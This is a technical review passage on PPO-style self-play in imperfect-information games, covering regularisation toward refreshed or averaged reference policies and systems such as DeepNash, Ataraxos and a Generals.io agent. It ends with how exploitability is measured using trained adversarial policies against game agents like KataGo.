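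The study by Yu and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent replication. It leaves out deep versions of CFR because of the earlier result, and it compares the older methods with MMD rather than plain PPO.

Newer versions of the game-theoretic algorithms remain largely untested against tuned PPO. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify game simulation as PSRO's main bottleneck. With 30 policies per player, for example, the metagame has 900 entries, and filling them in at the default of 1,000 games each takes 900,000 games. Their method avoids these simulations and keeps only a limited window of policies.

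*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) adds faster variants of CFR and lower-variance estimates. Its baselines include two older policy-gradient methods with hyperparameters taken from earlier papers. Reusing hyperparameters in this way had made PPO look weak. A fair comparison would tune the CFR and policy-gradient methods on the same games.

The study chose the best settings by computing exact exploitability, which nobody can do in a game like full-scale poker. A developer tuning an algorithm for such a game would have to use trained adversaries or direct matches, and might not find settings as good.

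### Low exploitability and convergence

Training stopped at 10 million steps, and preliminary runs suggested that all seven algorithms would have kept improving. The final ranking could therefore partly reflect which algorithms learn fastest.

Fan and Farina's 2026 follow-up supports the view that PPO had not reached its limit. Farina also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the follow-up is not fully independent. Each run in the follow-up used about 4.1 million games, or at least 20 million moves in tic-tac-toe. The tuned baselines, including PPO and MMD, had lower exploitability than in the 2025 study on the three games both studies used.

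Fan and Farina then reduced the noise in PPO's advantage estimates. In matching pennies with both players at even odds, heads and tails are equally good for player 1. But even with a perfect critic and λ = 1, generalised advantage estimation gives heads an advantage of +1 or −1, depending on what player 2 shows. Their estimator learns a value for each action from the full state of the game, including what the players can't see. When player 2 shows a side, the estimator compares the result with the value of that action, so a perfect critic leaves no noise and the estimated advantage is exactly zero.

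Their algorithm keeps PPO's clipping and fixed regularisation towards uniform play, but its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every tuned baseline in all three games. Since the regularisation alone cannot explain this difference, some of PPO's remaining exploitability must come from noise or slow learning.

But regularisation limits how low exploitability can go. *NashDreamer* points out that the version of MMD in the 2025 study has a fixed, uniform reference policy, so its exploitability generally stays above zero however long it trains. The same applies to PPO with a constant entropy bonus.

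Recent theory partly supports these experimental results. Liu et al. (2025), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play reaches a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information. The guarantee applies to the best policies in the run, which may not be the last ones. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, prove convergence for regularised policy gradients with alternating updates. Neither result covers PPO's clipped updates with neural networks, so the 7,000 runs remain the main evidence for that case.

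### From hidden moves to simultaneous moves

The games in the study are finite, and players take turns with partial information. In Shapley's discounted stochastic games, both players see the state and move at the same time. But a simultaneous move is equivalent to one that the opponent makes first and keeps hidden until both have chosen. In both settings, players have to randomise and two gradient learners cycle for the same reasons. The need for a stronger entropy bonus than in single-agent work should therefore carry over to Shapley's games, though the best coefficient will depend on the game.

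The results are less informative about the critic. In the board games, every episode soon ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which ties the critic's predictions to real outcomes. An endless discounted game has no final result, so the critic's targets always depend partly on its own predictions. Errors can then persist for longer, and a target critic or a second value network, neither of which the study varied, might make more difference than in a nine-cell board game.

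The ranking of the algorithms is the result least likely to carry over to fully observed games, because other algorithms can be used there. Repeatedly applying Shapley's operator works when players fully observe the state, and algorithms such as Nash-DQN build on it. It doesn't work when players have hidden information, because the value of a situation then depends on how the opponent is likely to have reached it. PPO's results against NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER don't show how it would compare with methods such as Nash-DQN.

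## Refreshed and averaged reference policies

PPO with a constant entropy bonus and MMD with a uniform reference generally do not reach equilibrium, so either the regularization has to weaken during training or the reference policy has to change. R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, periodically replaces the reference with the policy it has just learned. EMAgnet, a PPO variant from June 2026, uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference.

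### Why a fixed pull shifts the equilibrium

When a player mixes at equilibrium, every action in use has the same expected payoff, so the player gains nothing by changing the mix. A penalty for distance from a reference policy creates an incentive to move toward the reference, unless the reference is the equilibrium. The players therefore move away from the equilibrium until the payoffs and the penalty balance.

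Take a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 2 if both players show heads, wins nothing if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads a quarter of the time. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 as before, player 1's expected payoff is

(x + ½)(y + ½) − ¼

so gradient play circles exactly as it does in ordinary matching pennies, but around a different centre. Now add the earlier penalties for leaving even odds, τx²/2 and τy²/2. With τ = 0.5, the players settle at p = 0.40 and q = 0.20, where their summed exploitability is 0.20. With τ = 0.1 it is only 0.05, but the players then need smaller steps and more of them.

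Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) state this trade-off as a theorem in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. With exact payoffs, continuous time and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the players approach the shifted equilibrium of a matrix game exponentially, at a rate proportional to the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty therefore speeds convergence, but to an equilibrium other than that of the original game.

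### Replacing the reference

R-NaD, short for regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps.

1. Change the rewards. If player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, player 1's reward becomes r − τ log(π₁(a)/ρ₁(a)) + τ log(π₂(b)/ρ₂(b)), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reference policies. Player 2 receives the negative of this.
2. Train both players on the changed game until they are close to its equilibrium.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references, and return to step 1.

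R-NaD lowers a player's reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and raises the opponent's reward by the same amount. The modified game is therefore still zero-sum, so if it is fully observed, one critic can serve both players with a sign flip. *NashDreamer* contrasts this with MMD, which applies its penalty in the policy update and leaves the rewards unchanged. In R-NaD, the critic also learns to predict future penalties.

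The table shows the effect of refreshing the reference in the 2×2 game. The penalty is still quadratic with τ = 0.5, which makes the balance point easy to calculate, and the first reference gives each action equal probability. In each round the players train until they reach the balance point, which becomes the next reference.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
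| Player 1, chance of heads | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.260 | 0.224 | 0.238 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Player 2, chance of heads | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| Summed exploitability | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by τ/√(1 + τ²), which is 0.447 here. Exploitability rises slightly in round 3 even though the distance falls, because player 1 loses three times as much by showing heads too rarely as by showing it too often by the same amount. At τ = 2, each round would leave 89% of the distance, so a stronger pull toward the reference policy requires more refreshes.

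The general proof also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the reference. In a matrix game, this divergence falls at each refresh by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one, so it can stop falling only when a refresh no longer changes the policies. The penalty has zero slope at the reference, so if the players settle there, neither can gain by deviating under the original payoffs, and their policies are an equilibrium.

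Perolat and colleagues extended the result in 2020 to finite games with hidden information, on the condition that every equilibrium uses every action. This condition excludes many games, including any in which one action is always worse than another, but they conjectured that it is unnecessary. The theorem also assumes that the players solve each changed game exactly.

In experiments on Leduc poker, training converged even with a very strong pull toward the reference when the reference was refreshed every 75,000 steps, which makes the strength of the pull easier to choose. Gradually weakening the pull also worked well. The best run with this method reduced the pull from 1 to 0.05 and reached a summed exploitability of 0.10, but training could diverge when the final pull was too weak.

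### Refreshing too early

The pull is zero when a policy equals its reference, and it grows as the two separate. If the players refresh their references after every step, the pull is zero at every update. In the 2×2 game with step size 0.1 and τ = 0.5, they then follow plain gradient play and spiral outward, as in the earlier calculation. The next table shows their distance from equilibrium after 200 steps, relative to their starting distance. It assumes that their starting policies are the first references and are close enough to equilibrium that no probability reaches zero.

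| Steps between refreshes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 2.70 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

With fewer than eight steps between refreshes, the players move away from the equilibrium. Intervals of 100 steps or more waste most of those steps, because the players have already settled at a balance point. The best interval here is around 40 steps, slightly before the players settle, but it depends on the step size and the strength of the pull toward the reference policies.

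In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) analysed the interval for discrete steps in zero-sum matrix games and the broader class of monotone games. Within one interval, the distance to the current balance point shrinks exponentially, so an interval that grows with the logarithm of the total number of steps T is long enough. With exact gradients and a small constant step size, the exploitability of the last policies is then at most of order ln T/√T.

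With noisy gradients, the bound weakens to order ln T/T^(1/10). If we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. The bound still guarantees convergence, while Abe and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which optimistic multiplicative weights kept orbiting the equilibrium when the feedback was noisy. An optimistic step relies on the change between two successive gradients, which noise can easily swamp, but a pull towards a stored policy doesn't depend on that change.

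An abrupt change of reference disturbs the learning process. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2024) reduces this disturbance by pulling the players towards a blend of the latest reference and the first one. The first reference has weight 1/(k+1) in the kth interval, so by the ninth interval the latest reference makes up 90% of the blend. Blending gives a faster guaranteed convergence rate.

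### DeepNash

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and identifies the opponent's pieces mostly by fighting them. Its game tree has about 10^535 nodes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) trains DeepNash by self-play with R-NaD, without search.

They illustrate the method on ordinary matching pennies with a pull of 0.2 and a deliberately bad first reference, in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. At the first balance point, one player shows heads with probability 0.896 and the other with probability 0.263. Continuing the calculation gives probabilities of about 0.47 and 0.39 after the second round and 0.48 and 0.50 after the third.

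DeepNash used the same pull of 0.2. It kept each of the first hundred or so reference policies for 10,000 learning steps and each later one for 100,000. The published settings list a final stage with 35,000-step intervals, but training would reach the stated total of 7.21 million steps before that stage began. Each step used 768 games, so even the shortest interval covered about 7.7 million games. During the first half of each interval, the rewards blended the old reference with the new one.

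DeepNash combined refreshing with averaging. It kept a second network whose weights were an exponential moving average of the trained network's, moving 0.1% of the way toward them at each step. This averaged network supplied the value estimates for training, as a target critic does, and became the next reference policy at the end of each interval. The average covered roughly the last 1,000 steps, a tenth of the shortest interval.

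The actor followed neural replicator dynamics rather than PPO. This policy-gradient rule adjusts the network's raw action scores directly and has no clipped probability ratio. The log penalty also keeps every action's probability above zero, so DeepNash could make a rare blunder, and opponents could profit by making waiting moves until it did. The last part of training therefore removed actions with a probability below 3%.

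DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in both of the site's rankings. It won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. Nobody can compute exploitability in a game of this size, and the wins came from the whole system, including extra filtering of moves during play, so they are weak evidence about the refresh schedule. In the large comparison on smaller games, R-NaD usually did worse than tuned PPO.

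### A reference that never stops moving

The reference can also move slightly toward the current policy after every update, instead of being replaced at intervals. Sokota and colleagues tried this in 2022 with tabular policies. After each update, they set the reference to a weighted geometric average of its old value and the current policy, with a weight of 0.05 on the policy. On four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, the latest policies approached equilibrium, in some cases much faster than when the pull toward the reference was gradually weakened. The researchers tested one averaging speed and left a convergence proof to future work.

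The speed matters a great deal in the 2×2 game. Suppose the reference moves a fraction β of the way to the current policy after every step, with step size 0.1 and τ = 0.5 as before. After 200 steps, the distances are:

| Averaging rate β | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.72 | 2.1 |

With a well-chosen rate, an averaged reference policy outperforms every refresh interval in the previous table. A slow average behaves almost like a fixed reference. Above a rate of about 0.25, the reference follows the players' policies too closely to stop them from spiraling outward.

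Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, brought the idea to PPO. Averaging the probabilities in every situation is impractical with a neural network, so they average the weights θ instead. Training minimises

L_PPO(θ) + c · E[ KL(π_avg ‖ π_θ) ]

where L_PPO is the usual clipped loss and c sets the strength of the pull. The average starts as a copy of the initial network and follows the rule

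θ_avg ← (1 − β)θ_avg + βθ

According to the pseudocode, this happens after each pass over a batch. The pull stays constant during training, and both players use the same network.

EMAgnet changes the shape of the penalty as well as its target. It uses KL(π_avg ‖ π), which reverses the order of the arguments in MMD and R-NaD. This divergence grows without limit if the policy drops an action that the average still uses, so it strongly discourages dropping an action all at once. An entropy bonus has a finite maximum and discourages this less.

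### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better whatever the opponent does. A player never needs such an action to play an equilibrium, but a uniform reference policy pulls the player towards it as strongly as towards any other action. If the pull is strong enough to keep the player mixing among good actions, it also makes the player sometimes choose dominated ones.

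Maidment and colleagues tested this on three small games: Kuhn poker, a four-card version of Goofspiel, and rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. Each game came in three versions. The first was the standard game, and the second added a forfeit action to every decision, with a payoff 1 lower than the worst ordinary loss. In the third, a player had to walk across a grid to carry out an action and forfeited if time ran out. Both modified versions come from *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the Maidment paper and also used EMAgnet as one of its baseline solvers.

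On the grid, nearly every sequence of moves is a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, the grid is 5×5, each player gets four moves, and each of the three target squares is four moves away. At most 18 of the 625 sequences of moves reach a target, so a player who moves at random forfeits at least 97% of the time. The players can't see each other, so a program can calculate a walking policy's probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and forfeit, and then compute exploitability exactly.

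The baselines were two versions of PPO with an entropy bonus, which could fade linearly in one and faded according to a power law in the other. For every method and game, Maidment and colleagues tried 700 settings with three seeds each, then ran the best setting with 24 seeds. The table gives mean exploitability, averaged over the two players.

| Game | PPO, linear | PPO, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged weights |
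|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
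| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In standard rock-paper-scissors, the methods did not differ significantly. In each of the other eight games, at least one of EMAgnet's two policies was significantly better than both baselines.

Plots of the policies in grid rock-paper-scissors show how uniform regularisation fails. While the bonus was strong, the players mostly forfeited. Once it faded enough for them to reach the targets, it was too weak to keep them mixing actions, and they settled near a single action. With EMAgnet, the average policy stopped favouring forfeits as the current policy learned to avoid them, and the constant pull towards this average kept the players cycling close to the equilibrium.

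Dominated actions don't explain all of the gain, though. Rock-paper-scissors follows the expected pattern, since averaged weights had no advantage in the standard game, but their exploitability was 41% below the better baseline's with a forfeit action and 51% below it on the grid. In Goofspiel, however, the relative gain was 77% in the standard game and fell to 43% when forfeits were added. Standard Kuhn poker also showed a clear gain. Goofspiel and Kuhn poker do have some bad actions, such as folding the best card in Kuhn poker, but the constant pull and the reversed divergence may have helped as well. A run with EMAgnet's loss and a uniform reference would separate these explanations.

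The averaged weights were also significantly less exploitable than the latest policy in four of the nine games. Averaging a neural network's weights is not guaranteed to reduce exploitability, but the result is consistent with the latest policy circling while the average stays nearer the middle.

### A fighting game with a different ranking

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, July 2026) reports a less favourable result. All three had also worked on EMAgnet. Its training environment is built on Footsies, a simple two-player fighting game. A player loses the round when hit by a special attack, and can block only three attacks before becoming vulnerable. The players move simultaneously and see everything except a few details, such as whether the opponent is charging a special attack. The discount factor is 0.995. The game is therefore much closer to Shapley's model than the card and board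 games are, although computing exploitability exactly would take too much computation.

McDonald and colleagues trained four methods for 25 million steps with five seeds each:

- PPO with a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.025
- PPO with a coefficient that fell from 0.1 to zero
- EMAgnet
- prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), in which a fifth of the games are against stored older policies, mostly ones that the current policy tends to lose to

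Every seed of each method then played every seed of the others, which gave 2,400 games per pairing. EMAgnet's average return was positive against both versions of PPO, and PFSP's was positive against all three other methods.

To estimate exploitability, McDonald and colleagues froze each policy and used PPO to train three best responses to it, for a total of 15 per method. These adversaries earned their highest returns against EMAgnet, which made it the easiest method to exploit even though it had beaten PPO in direct play.

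The statistical evidence for this ranking is thin. McDonald and colleagues used Mann–Whitney tests, which compare ranks, and corrected for the number of comparisons. EMAgnet and PFSP differed significantly in how often they won against their adversaries (p = 0.048) and how often they drew (p = 0.045), and PFSP did better overall. EMAgnet did not differ significantly from either version of PPO. With five training runs per method, the tests could detect only large differences. The adversaries' returns are also only lower bounds on exploitability, and they all came from one algorithm with one group of settings.

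McDonald and colleagues warn that they tuned the methods only "naïvely", by trial and error, and make no definitive claim about which is better. EMAgnet's learning rate was ten times that of the other methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference policy. The higher learning rate alone may have made EMAgnet stronger and less stable.

Its averaging rate of 0.0001 may also be a problem. Training consisted of about 8,100 batches with eight passes over each. The paper says the average moved "after each PPO update", which could mean after every pass or once per batch. If it moved after every pass, as in the EMAgnet pseudocode, it covered about the last 15% of the run. If it moved only once per batch, the random initial weights would still have made up 44% of the average at the end, and the pull would have been towards a largely meaningless policy.

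Footsies also shows a general weakness of regularisation. One special attack requires holding a button for 15 steps and then pressing a direction, which random play achieves about 0.001% of the time. Almost no run learned to use it, and PPO with the fixed bonus learned it only briefly. An entropy bonus makes such a long sequence harder to carry out. A reference made from the policy's own past doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives little probability to an action that the policy has rarely tried.

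### Refresh rates and averaging speeds in practice

In theory, the reference policy should be refreshed only when the players are near the equilibrium of the current regularized game. With exact gradients, the interval between refreshes need only grow logarithmically with the length of training, but the theory doesn't give a usable interval for neural networks. Published intervals range from 10,000 to 100,000 learning steps. DeepNash used both extremes in one run, but changing the interval during training doesn't isolate its effect. Testing that effect would require training the same system with several intervals and comparing exploitability.

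The same is true of the averaging rate. Maidment and colleagues searched rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and kept the best for each game, but they do not report how much worse the other rates were. In the 2×2 game, a fivefold change in the rate turned almost perfect convergence into little or no progress. Neural networks may be less sensitive to the rate, since a search over 700 settings found good rates in most of the games. A developer who can do only a few runs still has little evidence for choosing a rate.

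It also seems that no one has directly compared a refreshed reference with an averaged one in the same PPO program. NashPG (Yu et al., 2025) adds periodic refreshes to PPO and EMAgnet adds an average, but they were tested against uniform references and on different games. No one has proved that either version of PPO converges, even with tables in place of networks. In a discounted stochastic game, the critic changes the payoffs in each state while the reference moves, so the speeds of the critic and the reference would probably need tuning together. This comparison would take little compute in FootsiesGym, although the exploitability figures would still depend on how good the adversaries are.

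## PPO-style self-play in Stratego and Generals.io

Two recent systems used PPO-style self-play at modest cost to beat the best human players at Stratego and Generals.io, two games with hidden information. Both are finite and end in an undiscounted win or loss. They are far too large for anyone to compute exploitability, so the evidence about the policies comes mainly from matches.

### Training the Generals.io agent

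Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Each player grows an army from a base, called the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. The players move simultaneously every half second. They see only the cells in and around their own territory, plus each side's total land and army. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for the two-player version, trained in seven days on four GPUs.

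One transformer with 15 million parameters plays both sides, always using the current policy. The actor and the critic share everything except their output layers. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. On each GPU, 512 games advance by 512 turns, which gives about 524,000 transitions from the two sides. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, with no other reward. Games still undecided after 2,048 turns count as draws.
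2. Generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.9 gives the advantages, and the program keeps only the quarter of the transitions with the largest absolute values.
3. The network makes one pass over these transitions. The loss combines PPO's clipped objective at ε = 0.2 with an entropy bonus and a critic loss.
4. A running average of the weights moves 0.1% of the way towards the new weights. This average plays the evaluation games but has no influence on training.

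The entropy coefficient falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 over 39,000 iterations, well below the 0.05 to 0.2 that worked best in Rudolph and colleagues' small games. The learning rate also falls, from 10⁻⁴ to about 2·10⁻⁵, and smaller steps need less regularization to stop two learners from cycling. Three runs with different schedules for both reached similar strength.

A policy that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so training begins with the generals two to six cells apart and increases the distance in stages. Lanier and colleagues showed that altered starting positions can bias the equilibrium players learn in games with hidden information. The last stage of training uses the distances of the full game, so any such bias should fade, though nobody has measured it.

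### Averaged weights against the latest weights

In three large runs, Straka and colleagues played the averaged weights against the latest weights for 500 games every 1,000 iterations. The averaged weights lost at first because they still contained much of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 on, they were ahead at every checkpoint of every run. Their mean lead was 65 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of 59%. By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or 55%.

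The averaged policy probably leads the latest policy because averaging removes errors that recent noisy updates introduced. Such errors should shrink as the learning rate falls, which fits the shrinking lead. The lead would not arise just from the latest policy circling an equilibrium while the average stays near the middle. In matching pennies, a policy at even odds scores exactly 50% against every opponent, however far that opponent has drifted. To score more, the averaged policy has to take advantage of something the latest policy does wrong. These games cannot show whether the average is also harder to exploit.

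### Training on the largest advantages

Straka and colleagues tested the filter by training five agents per setting for 24 hours on smaller boards. The last column compares the agents after roughly equal amounts of play.

| Share of transitions kept | Iterations in 24 hours | Elo after 24 hours | Elo at equal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9,448 | 1,991 | 1,557 |
| 50% | 6,870 | 1,956 | 1,855 |
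| 75% | 5,401 | 1,898 | 1,827 |
| 100% | 4,437 | 1,748 | 1,748 |

Most of the gain comes from reducing the compute per iteration. With the same amount of play, the advantage of keeping 50% or 75% is within two standard errors, and the 25% setting looks bad because two of its five runs were still stuck at an early stage.

When advantage estimates are noisy, the filter can favour the selected actions in some games. Straka and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it ranks transitions by absolute value and so keeps negative advantages as well. Take the earlier version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 2 for two heads, nothing for two tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. At equilibrium both players show heads a quarter of the time, and the game is worth −0.25 to player 1. If the critic is perfect and the advantage is the payoff minus this value, two heads give 2.25, two tails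 give 0.25 and a mismatch gives −0.75. Over all samples, these advantages cancel for each of player 1's actions. But the quarter of samples with the largest absolute advantages contains every pair of heads, half of the mismatches and no pair of tails. Training on only this quarter pushes player 1 towards heads and away from the equilibrium.

Exact advantages would all be zero here, so better estimates would remove the bias. The size of the bias in Generals.io is unknown. It would not necessarily show up in match results, since a policy can move away from equilibrium and still beat every opponent it plays.

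### Coordinated schedules in Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos for Stratego, the game that DeepNash played. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves, and both learn by self-play. Apart from the critic's part, the move network minimises

L_clip + 0.1 · KL(π ‖ π_old) + α · KL(π ‖ ρ)

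where L_clip is PPO's clipped loss with ε = 0.2. The fixed reference ρ picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. This is magnetic mirror descent with a clip added.

As in matching pennies, a weak pull causes little bias but needs small steps, which would make early training very slow. Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong pull and large steps and reduces both, which Sokota and colleagues call dynamic damping. At iteration t,

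α = 0.05 / t^0.3 and learning rate = 0.5 / t^1.1

with the learning rate limited to between 5·10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

| Iteration | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull α | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 |
| Learning rate, in millionths | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Over the whole run, the pull weakens by a factor of 24 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 20. The pull decreases proportionally faster than the learning rate at first, and more slowly later. The coefficient on the penalty for leaving π_old stays at 0.1.

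Sokota and colleagues found that the policy remained underdeveloped when the regularisation faded too slowly. When it faded too fast, the policy improved quickly at first, then lost its randomness, had little capacity to learn further and was often easy to exploit. In tests with three seeds, the learning-rate schedule, the fading pull and the advantage filter each made a material difference. The filter kept at most a quarter of the moves, as in Generals.io, but here it also improved learning per game and final strength. Averaged weights performed about as well as the latest weights or better, and their results varied less between seeds.

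Neither paper reports a run without the clip or with separate value networks for the two players. Both systems use a clip width of 0.2, which performed worst of the four widths tested in Fan and Farina's small games. But they make only one pass over each batch of moves, so the policy has fewer updates in which to drift from the snapshot that collected the data.

### Search as one more update

During a match, Ataraxos improves its policy for the current position before each move. A separate network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible layouts and plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, with the move network on both sides. The critic's estimates at the end of these continuations give each legal move a value q(a). The program then draws its move from

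π_search(a) ∝ [ exp(q(a)) · ρ(a)^0.002 · π(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022)

which is a single step of magnetic mirror descent. If two moves start out equally likely and one looks 0.01 better, its probability rises to 0.61. Without the factor for the network's own policy π, it would rise to 0.993.

Search raised the system's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo. Without the factor for π, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search. Removing the factor makes the search approximate a best response to the network itself, and Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the network's quirks, which other opponents don't share.

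### Results against people

| System | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io agent | Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | all human players over two months | 877 | 192 | 0 |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Ataraxos | visitors at the 2025 world championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are the two highest-rated human players of Generals.io. The Generals.io agent led the public ranking in all ten weeks of its deployment. Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

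Niemeijer's series was partly a test for weaknesses. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks for the 20 games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. He had more practice in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side. He lost 26–21, with three draws, to the network without search, then lost 31–14, with five draws, in another 50 games against the version with search. These results make it less likely that an expert can find a weakness in either system by hand in a few dozen games.

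### Past opponents and shaped rewards in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, an earlier PPO system, had a more complex training setup. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained it to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It played 80% of its training games against its current policy and 20% against older versions. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the older opponents were used to avoid strategy collapse, and each version's score determined how often it was chosen. The reward also included intermediate events, such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward, which kept the game zero-sum.

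The Generals.io agent shows that strong play doesn't always require training against past opponents or a shaped reward. Shaping still helped in Straka and colleagues' test, where an agent given a bonus for gaining land and army was 150 Elo stronger after 24 hours and about 90 Elo stronger after 48. They didn't test training against a pool of past opponents, which might have made the agent stronger or harder to exploit.

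### Why wins cannot bound exploitability

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of their code, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and evenly matched teams average zero, the second agent gained at least 0.96 per game by exploiting a weakness that OpenAI Five's games against the public had not revealed.

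A human opponent's average result against an agent, like a trained adversary's, gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game against Ataraxos, so a best response would gain at least −0.7. But a best response always gains at least zero, so a losing opponent's result adds no information about exploitability.

More games of the same kind don't help much. If an agent always loses from some unusual position, and that position never comes up in 10,000 ladder games, one can be 95% confident that ladder opponents reach it in fewer than 0.03% of games. A best response would steer towards it every time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that wins can even come from brittleness, because a policy that exploits common flaws in its opponents may itself be exploitable.

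Losses on a ladder are also hard to interpret, because an equilibrium policy would lose some games to weak players in a game with random maps and hidden armies. The Generals.io agent lost 12% of its games to people rated below 80, on a scale where the best players exceed 100.

### Opponents trained against a fixed agent

A trained adversary is a much harder test. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the policies of simulated robots and used PPO with γ = 0.99 to train adversaries against them. The robots had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The robots' games are closer to Shapley's model than Stratego is, since the players move simultaneously and observe each other's positions.

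In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% after training for less than 3% as long as the runner. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. A runner that could not see its opponent's position beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did much worse against the normal blocker. On the same ±1 scale, the adversary gained 0.78 over the normal blocker, so the original pair was at least that far from equilibrium.

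Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. But the attack doesn't always work. In a sumo game, adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of three victims, and the attack performed poorly with four-legged robots.

Those robots were not especially skilled, but much stronger agents can also be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The training took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It wins by luring KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones die, but it loses to human amateurs. In *Can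 Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

| Go system | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after training on known attacks, 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more such training, 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
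| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of KataGo's network | 65,536 | 78% |

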